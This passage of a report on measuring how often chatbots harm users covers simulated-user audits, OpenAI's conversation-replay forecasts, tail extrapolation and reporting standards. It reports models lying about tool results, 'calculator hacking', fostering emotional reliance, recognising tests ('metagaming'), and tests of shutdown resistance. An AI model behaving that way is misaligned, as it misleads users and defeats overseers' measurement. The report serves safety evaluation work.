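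Profiles designed to provoke failures push the estimate up much more clearly. SIM-VAIL instructed its simulated users to write messages likely to draw out a failure, and ImpactBench gave its users a hidden aim of causing one. Few real people with depression talk to a chatbot for that purpose, and most have days when they only want help with something ordinary, such as a recipe. A simulated user can be both too cooperative in style and too determined to cause a failure. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out, and their net effect probably differs between kinds of harm.

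### Weighting the profiles

Even perfectly realistic simulated users would not give a population's risk unless the tester knew how common each kind of user was. If w is the share of real users who fit a profile and R is the per-user risk for that profile, then

population risk = the sum, over all profiles, of w × R.

The shares must add up to 100%, so the profiles have to include people with no particular vulnerability. Here is an invented example.

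| Profile | Share of users | Six-month risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No particular vulnerability | 95% | 0.1% | 0.095% |
| Low mood, seeks reassurance | 4.9% | 2% | 0.098% |
| Signs of mania, seeks approval for risky plans | 0.1% | 60% | 0.060% |

The population risk is about 0.25%. Simply averaging the three profiles' risks would give 20.7%, about eighty times too high. The first group has by far the lowest risk but contributes more to the population risk than the third, so a test that included only vulnerable users could miss a large share of the people harmed.

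To estimate a per-turn rate, the tester would have to weight each group by its share of turns instead of its share of users. These shares can differ a lot, because a person in a manic episode may write all night.

No published study appears to give these shares for SIM-VAIL's 30 profiles, and they would be hard to obtain. Based on OpenAI's weekly figure, anywhere from 0.07% to about 1.8% of users could show possible signs of psychosis or mania within six months. If these users faced a 60% risk, they would add between 0.04 and 1.1 percentage points to the population risk. The tester also needs to know what these users want from the chatbot, since SIM-VAIL's results depended strongly on the combination of vulnerability and aim.

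A partial solution is iterative proportional fitting, which LifeSim uses to balance its sample of users. The tester starts with a table of vulnerabilities and aims, scales the rows to match the known share of each vulnerability, then scales the columns to match the known share of each aim, and repeats until both fit. However, the link between vulnerabilities and aims still comes from the tester's starting guess. If people with mania are unusually likely to seek approval for risky plans and the starting table doesn't reflect this, the final table will give too little weight to these users, who are at the highest risk.

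Weighting also can't correct for simulated users who behave unlike real ones. If the 60% comes from a simulated user told to provoke a failure on every turn, multiplying it by the true number of people with mania still gives too high a figure.

### Checking a simulator against real people

The best check of a simulator would be whether it can predict what happened to real people. A tester could give it each person's answers to an initial questionnaire and their first week of messages, let it continue for the following months with the same chatbot, and compare the results with the person's real history. The tester should compare how often people came back, how long they stayed, what they discussed and how much they differed from one another. A simulator that gets the average right but makes everyone alike would miss the people who use the chatbot most and those who are most vulnerable.

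*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews several trials that could supply part of this evidence. In a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, people talked to a ChatGPT model about personal subjects and reported how lonely they felt and how much they socialised. Other trials lasted from three to twelve weeks and measured intimacy, psychological dependence or the effects of a sycophantic chatbot. Some trials randomly assigned people to different versions of a chatbot. A good simulator should reproduce the difference between the versions, which is a stronger test than writing plausible messages. Researchers could also use the questions about certainty that Morrin recommends to measure how far a reply shifts a belief, instead of guessing 1% or 5%.

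These trials are short, and participants drop out. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that people may behave differently when they know researchers are recording them. Histories from ordinary use, such as the six months of Copilot conversations that Hicke and Tomlinson studied, would avoid some of these problems. Logs record what people wrote but not how they felt, so trials and logs complement each other.

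A simulator's estimates are hardest to check for rare harms. To measure a six-month risk of 1% with a standard error of a fifth of its value, researchers would need about 2,500 real histories, which would contain about 25 affected people. For a risk of 0.1%, they would need about 25,000. Researchers will therefore probably have to show that a simulator predicts common events accurately, such as a chatbot agreeing with a mistaken belief, before anyone relies on its estimates of rare ones. In conversation replay, a new model writes the next reply in a real past conversation, so researchers don't have to invent the user's messages.

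### A sketch of an audit

Suppose a developer wants to estimate a new chatbot's six-month risk with 3,000 simulated histories, and the true figures are those in the weighting example. The estimate is most precise if the number of histories for each profile is proportional to w × √(R × (1 − R)). The developer doesn't know R in advance but could estimate it roughly from a pilot.

| Profile | Histories | Turns in each | Total turns | Expected histories with a harmful reply |
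|---|---|---|---|---|
| No particular vulnerability | 2,400 | 400 | 960,000 | 2.4 |
| Low mood, seeks reassurance | 550 | 1,000 | 550,000 | 11 |
| Signs of mania, seeks approval for risky plans | 50 | 5,400 | 270,000 | 30 |

Most of the work goes into ordinary users, whereas current tests divide their effort the opposite way. About 43 of the 3,000 histories would contain a harmful reply. The unweighted risk would be 1.4%, but the weighted estimate would be about 0.25%, give or take roughly 0.13 percentage points. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the two or three cases expected among ordinary users.

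The 2,400 ordinary histories should each come from a different simulated person. If the developer ran one profile 2,400 times, the results would show only how chance changes one person's history. LifeSim has a pool of a million profiles, built partly from social media data, so variety on this scale is feasible, but the developer would need to reweight the pool to match its chatbot's users.

Simulating the 1.78 million turns would require three models: one to play the user, one to reply and one to judge. If each processes 8,000 input tokens per turn, the total is about 43 billion tokens. At an assumed price of $2 per million, that costs about $85,000, plus the cost of the tokens the models generate. E2Sim's calendar cost $6.83 for ten people over seven days. At the same rate, a calendar for 3,000 people over 180 days would cost about $53,000.

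The cost of a simulation depends most on how much earlier conversation the chatbot rereads at each turn. If each turn adds 300 tokens and the chatbot rereads the whole history every time, it would read 4.4 billion tokens for one user over 5,400 turns, a hundred times as many as with a limit of 8,000 tokens per turn. Dividing the history into sessions and carrying over a short memory avoids most of this cost, and is more realistic if the product works the same way. Either way, the audit should use the full product, including its memory and safety filters.

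The developer would also have to pay for people's time. If the judge wrongly flags 1 acceptable reply in 10,000, reviewers would have to read about 180 false alarms as well as the real cases. They should also read some complete histories without any flags, to look for harm that built up through replies that each seemed acceptable. Clinicians could compare simulated and real histories without knowing which are which. A second run with a different model playing the users would show how much the result depends on the choice of model.

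Simulating more histories would not correct a wrong weight. If 0.3% of users showed signs of mania instead of the assumed 0.1%, the true risk would be 0.37% instead of the estimated 0.25%, an error almost as large as the margin of error from sampling. Doubling the number of histories would cut that margin by only about 30%, so after a first run the developer might learn more by measuring the mix of real users than by simulating more histories.

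## Can developers forecast the rate of harm before release?

Developers can usually forecast to within a factor of two how often a new chatbot will misbehave, if the misbehaviour is common enough to appear in a few hundred thousand replies. Forecasts of rarer harms are much less reliable, and no published forecast gives the share of users a harm will affect.

Researchers have tried two methods, conversation replay and extrapolation. Replay measures fairly common failures in ordinary use. Extrapolation tries to estimate the risk of failures too rare to appear in a replay. It starts from how likely each input in a sample is to produce a harmful response, then projects the highest likelihood among a much larger number of inputs.

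### Conversation replay in five steps

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe OpenAI's version of replay, Deployment Simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The developer first picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message (the prefix) and discards the rest. The new model then writes one reply to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product. Next, an automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. The developer then finalises the judge's instructions for each category, and the share of replies the judge flags becomes the forecast. After release, the same judge labels real conversations with the new model, which shows how accurate the forecast was.

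The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four "Thinking" models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), which reason before they answer. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast rates for 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate, help with self-harm, and replies that reinforce delusions. The others were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about the results of a search.

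Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, because the team made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts in retrospect. They registered a first set of GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and revised the forecasts before looking at the real rates. Once they had seen the results, they corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods, and both corrections made replay look worse by comparison.

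### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main alternative to replay was OpenAI's existing safety test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the categories, all of them disallowed content. Over three releases, the real rate in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the test's six wrong predictions were for extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test could not detect a change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, replay was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times.

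For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared replay with the simpler assumption that every rate would stay where it had been under GPT-5.2. Replay was closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its overall score was slightly worse. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Replay is therefore most useful when a rate changes a lot, although a developer doesn't know in advance which categories those will be.

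The table shows seven of the categories, with rates per 100,000 turns.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
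| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

Replay predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. Its largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 was 21 times too low.

The last three rows matter most for vulnerable users, and in all three the old rate was closer to the real rate than the forecast was. If the forecast used about 200,000 replies, its figure for delusions and mania comes from only about six cases, and its figure for emotional reliance from about 21. Chance could explain the error for delusions and mania, but 21 cases are too many for chance to explain a real rate of emotional reliance three times higher than forecast.

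OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, across all the releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, but the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 in its own conversations, so that any difference from the real rate had to come from the test conditions. Most of the largest errors came from those conditions, including the one on calculator hacking. The team suspects that the replay generated its replies through different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since fixed. With perfect test conditions, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

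Tool responses are harder to reproduce, because a web page or file may have changed since the original conversation. For coding agents, the team had another language model imitate these responses. When that model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier tool use, a detector could no longer distinguish replayed work from real work. OpenAI has continued to use replay for coding agents, and its system card for GPT-6 Astra includes forecasts for its internal ones.

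Replay can also reveal failures nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before release. An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. A behaviour occurring once in 35,000 turns would have appeared about 20 times in that sample, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times was only 0.5%. The team assumed that their audit catches any behaviour that appears at least ten times, but the only evidence for this is that it caught one fairly common behaviour.

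### Can the model tell that it is a test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in three ways for GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was real or a test. They searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They also searched the reasoning for "metagaming", any reasoning about how the model is being overseen.

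| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Replay nearly matched real use on the first measure and was within a factor of 2.6 on the others. The copy that classified the conversations relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Its mistakes on real conversations mostly involved people testing the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

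This is replay's clearest advantage over invented conversations, but in the comparison GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. Before a release, the new model continues a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies. A sufficiently capable model might notice that those replies do not sound like its own, which the experiment did not test.

### What can outsiders learn from public conversations?

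Independent auditors can't see private ChatGPT conversations, so OpenAI tested whether public conversations from WildChat could be used instead. WildChat's conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when people received free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts picked the better of two models in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

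Some forecasts miss by much more than the average. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. Hiding the model's reasoning from the judge, as an outside auditor would usually have to, raised the average error on dishonest behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

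Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that holds long, probing conversations with a model, and their ranking by flagged replies was nearly identical to their ranking by Petri score. Sheahan and Carroll do not know whether both methods pick up a general tendency to behave well or Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults instead of the serious ones it tests for. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models, though replacing GPT-5.4 with another OpenAI model barely changed the order.

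WildChat provides little evidence about months of use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. With 100,000 replies, an auditor can reliably detect only failures that occur at least once in about 33,000 turns. Sheahan and Carroll call for public collections of longer conversations that span several sessions. An auditor would need such collections to study a harm that builds up over time.

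### What replay leaves out

Replay forecasts a rate per turn, and a harm can be too rare for replay to measure but still reach many people. OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing no cases. The rate would have to be about 1 in 67,000 for the sample to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. If all turns carried the same independent risk, a harm that occurs once in 200,000 turns would still reach 2.7% of users who each had 5,400 turns.

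Each prefix also gets only one reply, so the forecast estimates the average query risk but not how the risk is spread over inputs. Two harmful replies in 200,000 could come from two prefixes that nearly always fail, or from a tiny risk on every prefix. The developer could find out with little extra compute by sampling another hundred replies to each of those two prefixes. If most are harmful, a particular kind of message is the problem, and the developer can look for more messages of that kind.

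In a replay, the older model wrote every chatbot reply before the last one, so the user cannot react to the new model. Replay could therefore miss a new model's tendency to steer conversations in a worse direction. Suppose the chance of a harmful reply is 1 in 100,000 in most conversations but 1 in 1,000 once the chatbot has partly agreed with a delusion. The old model has partly agreed with one in 0.1% of prefixes, while the new model would do so in 1%. Replay would forecast 1.1 harmful replies per 100,000 turns, but the real rate would be 2.0. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. But those estimates average over all traffic, so a problem confined to long conversations would barely change them.

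Finally, the study excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, Temporary Chats (which do not appear in a user's history), and users who do not let OpenAI train on their conversations. People who want to discuss suicide or an affair may be especially likely to use Temporary Chats. If so, the forecasts omit a disproportionate share of sensitive conversations, though no published figure shows how large that share is.

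### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

Jones and colleagues developed their method for failures that do not appear in a test. Even when every sampled reply is harmless, some inputs have a higher query risk than others, and the highest risks in a small sample can indicate the risks in a larger one.

The forecasts cover three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest query risk among n inputs. Behaviour frequency is the share of inputs whose query risk exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful reply when the model answers each input once.

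The method first converts each query risk Q into a score,

s = −log(−log Q),

where log is the natural logarithm. The score rises with the risk. It is −2.63 for a risk of one in a million and −2.22 for 1 in 10,000. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, shows that the highest value in a large sample tends to follow one of three distributions under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of exceeding s is

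1 − e^(−e^(−(s − μ)/β)),

where μ and β set its position and spread. For large s, this is almost exactly e^(−(s − μ)/β), and its logarithm is a straight line in s. So among the riskiest inputs,

log(share of inputs that score above s) = a × s + b,

where a is negative. The worst of n inputs should be near the score that only a share 1/n of inputs exceed. Setting the share to 1/n gives

s = −(log n + b) / a,

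and converting the score back gives a forecast risk of e^(−e^(−s)). To find a and b, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test.

For example, in a test of 1,000 inputs, the fitted line might put the top 1% at a query risk of 1 in 1,000,000 and the top 0.1% at 1 in 10,000. If the risk is written as a power of 10, each tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4, then to −2.7 (about 1 in 460) and −1.8 (about 1 in 60).

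| Number of inputs | Forecast worst-query risk |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

The forecast is sensitive to small changes in the line. If the line put the top 0.1% at 1 in 32,000, about a third of the original figure, the forecast for 100,000 inputs would fall to 1 in 340, nearly six times lower. With only ten points, chance alone could easily shift the line that much.

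### How well does extrapolation work?

In the main experiment, a Claude model without the usual safeguards wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For four Anthropic models, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time.

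The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The average absolute error was below two percentage points, so most of these errors concerned tiny probabilities. A difference that small matters little for one query, but over billions of queries it can determine whether the harm ever occurs.

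Forecasts of how often a behaviour would occur were typically off by a factor of about 6, compared with several thousand for the bell curve. Forecasts of aggregate risk were off by a factor of about 20 when the test had 1,000 queries.

These results are for the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which a computer can calculate without sampling any replies. But a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full replies to each of 10,000 requests and counted the replies that contained a telling keyword. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of only about 1.5, but the forecasts extended to at most 10,000 requests, and the risks were high enough to measure by direct sampling.

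They also tested the method on more ordinary uses. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a legal or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power or resist being shut down. The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by about five percentage points on average. This suggests that the straight line also applies beyond requests for dangerous information, although a model's choice between two options may not predict how it behaves in a conversation.

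### Rewording and unseen requests

Harmless changes of wording make such forecasts harder, because a test usually contains each request in only one form. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request often shifted its query risk by several powers of ten. On a subset of 100 requests, sampled 100 times each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewordings. A test that tried only the original wordings would have missed most of the riskiest inputs, on which extrapolation depends.

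Angell and colleagues used the rewordings to predict the risk from requests the model had not yet seen. If F(τ) is the share of tested requests with a query risk of at most τ, then

probability that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ = 1 − F(τ)^n.

If 1 in 1,000 tested requests has a query risk above 10%, for example, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 will. The formula needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it can't predict risks higher than the highest one in the test. If no tested request has a risk above 50%, F(0.5) is 1, and the predicted chance that one will ever appear is zero. The Gumbel line can estimate how quickly the share of requests above a given risk falls beyond the observed values.

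The test of the formula used a random 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to predict the risks of the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the random split made this an easy test. Each request had 25 versions, and the chance that none of them landed in the 30% is about 1 in 7,500, so nearly every request in the 70% was a rewording of one already measured. Holding back every version of some requests, or all the requests on some subjects, would show whether the formula works for new requests.

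Their estimates of query risk, which come from importance sampling, could also replace the fixed sentences that Jones and colleagues used. A developer could combine the two methods by estimating query risk this way for several thousand real prefixes from a replay, then extrapolating from the riskiest prefixes to failures too rare for the replay to detect. No published study appears to have done this.

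### Will future conversations resemble past ones?

Both methods assume that people will write to the new model much as they wrote to the old one. Replay offers some direct evidence on this, because Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's simulated rates in GPT-5.2's conversations with its simulated rates in its own conversations. The comparison measures the combined effect of changes in what users write and in the chatbot's earlier replies. This effect accounts for the largest remaining error, a factor of about 2.5. The assumption therefore held fairly well, but the two models were similar and were released a few months apart.

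Behaviour also changed while a single model was in use, and the typical variation from week to week was larger than the typical difference between successive releases. Some of this variation came from OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions rather than from users. Still, Williams and colleagues concluded that they should probably have sampled only the most recent conversations instead of a long period.

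WildChat is a harsher test because its conversations are two to three years old. The forecasts remained useful for ordinary chat but failed badly for tools and agents, which people hardly used in 2023. Forecasts could fail in a similar way when a developer adds a new feature to a chatbot, such as long-term memory or a voice that sounds like a friend. None of the old prefixes would come from conversations with that feature, so replaying more of them would not help.

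Jones and colleagues did not test this assumption, because they drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source. They acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that people find new uses for one as it improves. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* presents its probabilities as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as forecasts of real use. Its estimates depended heavily on the choice of prompts.

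A developer could reduce the problem by first releasing the model to a small share of users. Replaying their conversations would capture the new habits, and Jones and colleagues suggest updating the extrapolation as real queries arrive. However, early users may differ from later ones, and a few weeks of conversations would miss habits that take months to form.

### Sampling risky conversations more heavily

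To reach rarer failures, Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling, a variant of the weighted sampling that Pinterest uses. The developer sorts prefixes into groups, or strata, by how risky they look, replays the risky groups more heavily, and then corrects for this:

estimated rate = the sum, over all strata, of (share of real turns) × (share of sampled replies that are harmful).

Suppose a classifier marks 0.1% of prefixes as risky, and 9 in 10,000 replies to these are harmful, compared with 1 in 10 million replies to the rest. The overall rate is one in a million. A uniform sample of 200,000 prefixes would have an 82% chance of containing no harmful reply. If the developer instead samples 100,000 prefixes from each group, the risky group should produce about 90 harmful replies. Multiplying the rate of harm in that group by 0.1% gives 0.9 per million, with a relative error of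 about 11%. The ordinary group will almost certainly produce no harmful replies, so the estimated overall rate will be about a tenth too low.

The estimate is good in this example because the classifier found most of the danger, but the sample can't confirm that it did. Even with 100,000 clean replies from the ordinary group, the rule of three allows a rate of up to 30 per million in that group, thirty times the true total rate. Stratified sampling therefore lowers the detection floor for harms a classifier can flag, but barely changes it for other harms. Williams and colleagues point out that it also doesn't help with dangers that only a new feature brings out.

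### From a forecast to a per-user risk

OpenAI removed account identifiers before the analysis. This protects users, but it means nobody can tell whether ten harmful replies went to ten people or to one. The table shows how large a difference this makes. It applies the earlier formula for unequal users to people with 5,400 turns each, using the forecast and real rates for encouraging emotional reliance, which were 10.6 and 32.1 per 100,000 turns.

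| Evenness, k | Users affected at the forecast rate | Users affected at the real rate |
|---|---|---|
| All users alike | 44% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 25% |
| 0.01 | 4.0% | 5.0% |

These percentages are only illustrative, because they rely on an automated judge's labels and few people send 30 messages a day. But they show that the unknown variation in risk between users can matter far more than the threefold error in the forecast. If the harm is concentrated in a few people, tripling the rate barely changes how many users it reaches, though each affected user receives about three times as many harmful replies.

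To measure the spread, a developer would need to know which turns belong to the same person. It could replace each account name with a random code used only for the study, and record the time and session of each turn. The simplest design is to choose users at random and replay every turn of their histories with the new model. For 3,000 users with an average of 400 turns each, the model would generate 1.2 million replies, which is about the number of conversations in OpenAI's study. The share of users with at least one harmful reply would be a direct forecast of per-user risk, although the old model would still have written the earlier part of every conversation.

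A smaller study would link turns only for users who already have a harmful reply. At the real rate for emotional reliance, the developer would find about 64 such users by replaying 200,000 turns, and could then replay 1,000 other turns from each of them. If everyone faces the same risk, those 64,000 replies should include about 20 harmful ones. If k is 0.1, they should include about 230, and if k is 0.01, about 2,100. Replaying about a third more turns would therefore be enough to distinguish the rows of the table.

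Extrapolation also requires linking each user's conversations. Jones and colleagues' aggregate risk for 5,400 queries would equal a person's six-month risk only if that person's messages were a random sample of all users' messages. With linked histories, a developer could combine the risks of each user's queries into one risk for that user, then fit the Gumbel line to the ten users with the highest risks. This would forecast the risk to the worst-off person among a million users, rather than the risk from the worst of a million messages.

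## Which figures should a deployer report?

A deployer should report the share of its users who receive a harmful reply within a stated period. It should also report the rate of harmful replies per turn, the results for the worst-off users, and the size and errors of the test behind these figures. System cards mostly give scores on difficult test conversations, which help readers compare models but don't let them work out how many people a chatbot harms.

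### What companies publish now

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, begins its safety results with eight kinds of disallowed content, from gore to self-harm. The score for each is the share of conversations in OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test in which the model's last reply followed OpenAI's policy. OpenAI ran this test without the live product's extra safeguards. For the long conversations with simulated users, the score is the share of the chatbot's messages that followed the policy. OpenAI warns that neither set of conversations represents average traffic.

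The tables for these tests don't give confidence intervals or sample sizes, though a reader can sometimes work out the sample size. All six extremism scores match 48, 49 or 50 passes out of 53 to the three decimal places OpenAI prints, so the test probably had 53 conversations. With 48 passes, the 95% confidence interval for the pass rate runs from 79% to 97%. A test of that size can reliably detect only failures that occur in at least 1 in 18 such conversations.

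Intervals would also help with the card's results for users under 18, which OpenAI published for the first time. The score for eating disorders rose from 63.5% with the previous model to 80.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol, yet OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences. If OpenAI used an ordinary 5% test and tested each model on the same number of independent conversations, a rise that large would fail to reach significance only with about 50 or fewer conversations per model.

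The card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, gives 95% intervals for one test, in which the model faces a fixed set of jailbreaks. In another test, an attacker adapts over several turns, and OpenAI reports how often the model withstands all n attempts for different values of n. This measure has the same form as per-user risk, with an attacker's attempts in place of a user's turns. The August card also gives both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of replies with at least one wrong claim. OpenAI already publishes cumulative figures for attacks and errors, and could do the same for users.

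Other companies use other units. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gave scores per prompt with margins of error. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro, from the same month, gave percentage changes from the previous model instead of rates. The closest figures to a rate in real use come from research papers, such as the rates per conversation that Sharma and colleagues found for Claude and OpenAI's replay forecasts per turn. The original GPT-5.6 system card later included a section in which OpenAI used replay to forecast changes in disallowed content.

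OpenAI has also begun to publish figures about people. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), the company's first report on teenage use said that fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch. That share is more useful for safety than the 15-minute average, which hides the heaviest users. OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder, the teenager took a break or left within five minutes. Some would have left anyway, so the reminder's effect is unclear without a comparison to similar conversations that had none. None of these figures measures how safely the chatbot replies.

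### A specimen report

Suppose two companion-chatbot services each have a million users, who each send 30 messages a day. Both chatbots give one harmful reply per 100,000 turns. On Service A, every user faces the same risk. On Service B, about 1% of users receive 80% of the harmful replies, as in the earlier illustration, and it is the same 1% all year. On both services, 10% of users are minors and 1% show signs of serious distress.

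Each company follows 20,000 randomly chosen users for a year. A judge screens all 219 million turns, and people review every reply it flags. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals that account only for sampling error.

| Figure | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies per 100,000 turns | 1.0 (0.96 to 1.04) | 1.0 (0.86 to 1.14) |
| Severe harmful replies per 100,000 turns | 0.1 | 0.1 |
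| Users affected within 30 days | 0.9% (0.8% to 1.0%) | 0.6% (0.5% to 0.8%) |
| Users affected within 180 days | 5.3% (4.9% to 5.6%) | 1.8% (1.7% to 2.0%) |
| Users affected within 365 days | 10.4% (9.9% to 10.8%) | 2.5% (2.2% to 2.7%) |
| Rate for the user at the 99th percentile, per 100,000 turns | 1 | 27 |
| Rate for the user at the 99.9th percentile, per 100,000 turns | 1 | 150 |
| Hazard per 100,000 turns: turns 1–10, 11–50, after 50 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 4 |
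| Minors affected within 180 days | 5.3% (4% to 6%) | 2.5% (2% to 3%) |
| Users in distress affected within 180 days | 5.3% (2% to 9%) | 50% (43% to 57%) |
| Detection floor, share of users in a year | 0.017% | 0.017% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Judge's false flags before human review | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The per-turn rate is the best figure for noticing that an update has made a chatbot worse, but here it is the same for two very different services. Service B's interval is wider because its harmful replies come from fewer people.

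The share of users affected distinguishes the services if the period is long enough. After 30 days, the shares are similar, at 0.9% and 0.6%. Over a year, Service A's share grows almost twelvefold and Service B's only fourfold, because Service B keeps giving harmful replies to the same people. Publishing the share for all three periods therefore gives readers a rough measure of how persistent the risk is, even if the company publishes no data on individuals.

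These shares alone favor Service B, but its affected users receive an average of 4.5 harmful replies a year, compared with 1.1 on Service A. The percentiles show this difference. The user at Service B's 99.9th percentile can expect about 16 harmful replies a year. That figure is the least certain in the table because only 20 of the 20,000 sampled users lie above it, so the company would have to estimate it from a fitted curve and check the curve against a later period.

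Service B could use the hazard by conversation length to help find a remedy. Its hazard after the 50th turn is eight times that in the first ten turns, although only a tenth of its turns come that late. The company might try carrying less of a long conversation forward, or checking late replies more strictly. It should first check that the rise doesn't come only from high-risk users having longer conversations.

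A deployer that reports results for minors should also publish how often its age estimates are wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that the teenage version switches on when a user states an age from 13 to 17 or when the system estimates that they are under 18. Results for users of that version would leave out every teenager misclassified as an adult, and those teenagers also miss the extra protection.

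Distress is even harder to identify. Mitchell and colleagues warn that models that infer psychological state from a person's writing can be biased, and that the models' scores are only weak approximations. The example services also have just 200 distressed users in their samples. A weighted sample with more of these users would narrow the interval.

Deployers should report severe harms separately because the total can fall even as severe harms become more common. If the rate of mild harms fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per 100,000 turns while the rate of severe harms doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, the total would fall by half.

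Readers can use the last three rows to judge how far to trust the others. With a detection floor of 0.017%, the companies could report that no sampled user received a certain kind of reply even though about 170 of their million users receive it each year. The judge's errors show how much depends on the reviewers, who would have to read about 22,000 false flags and 2,000 correct ones for each service.

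All of these figures should describe the complete product, including its safeguards. The main tests in OpenAI's cards leave the safeguards out, while the tests for users under 18 on GPT-6 Astra kept the teenage protections in place. Both approaches are reasonable for studying a model, but only testing with the protections in place resembles what a user receives.

### What social-media companies count

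Social-media companies have published rates of rare harms for years. YouTube's violative view rate, introduced in 2021, is the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. YouTube estimates it by sending a sample of videos to human reviewers. For the last quarter of 2020, the rate was 0.16% to 0.18%. Meta publishes a similar measure for Facebook, called prevalence, and Dobi and colleagues describe Pinterest's version.

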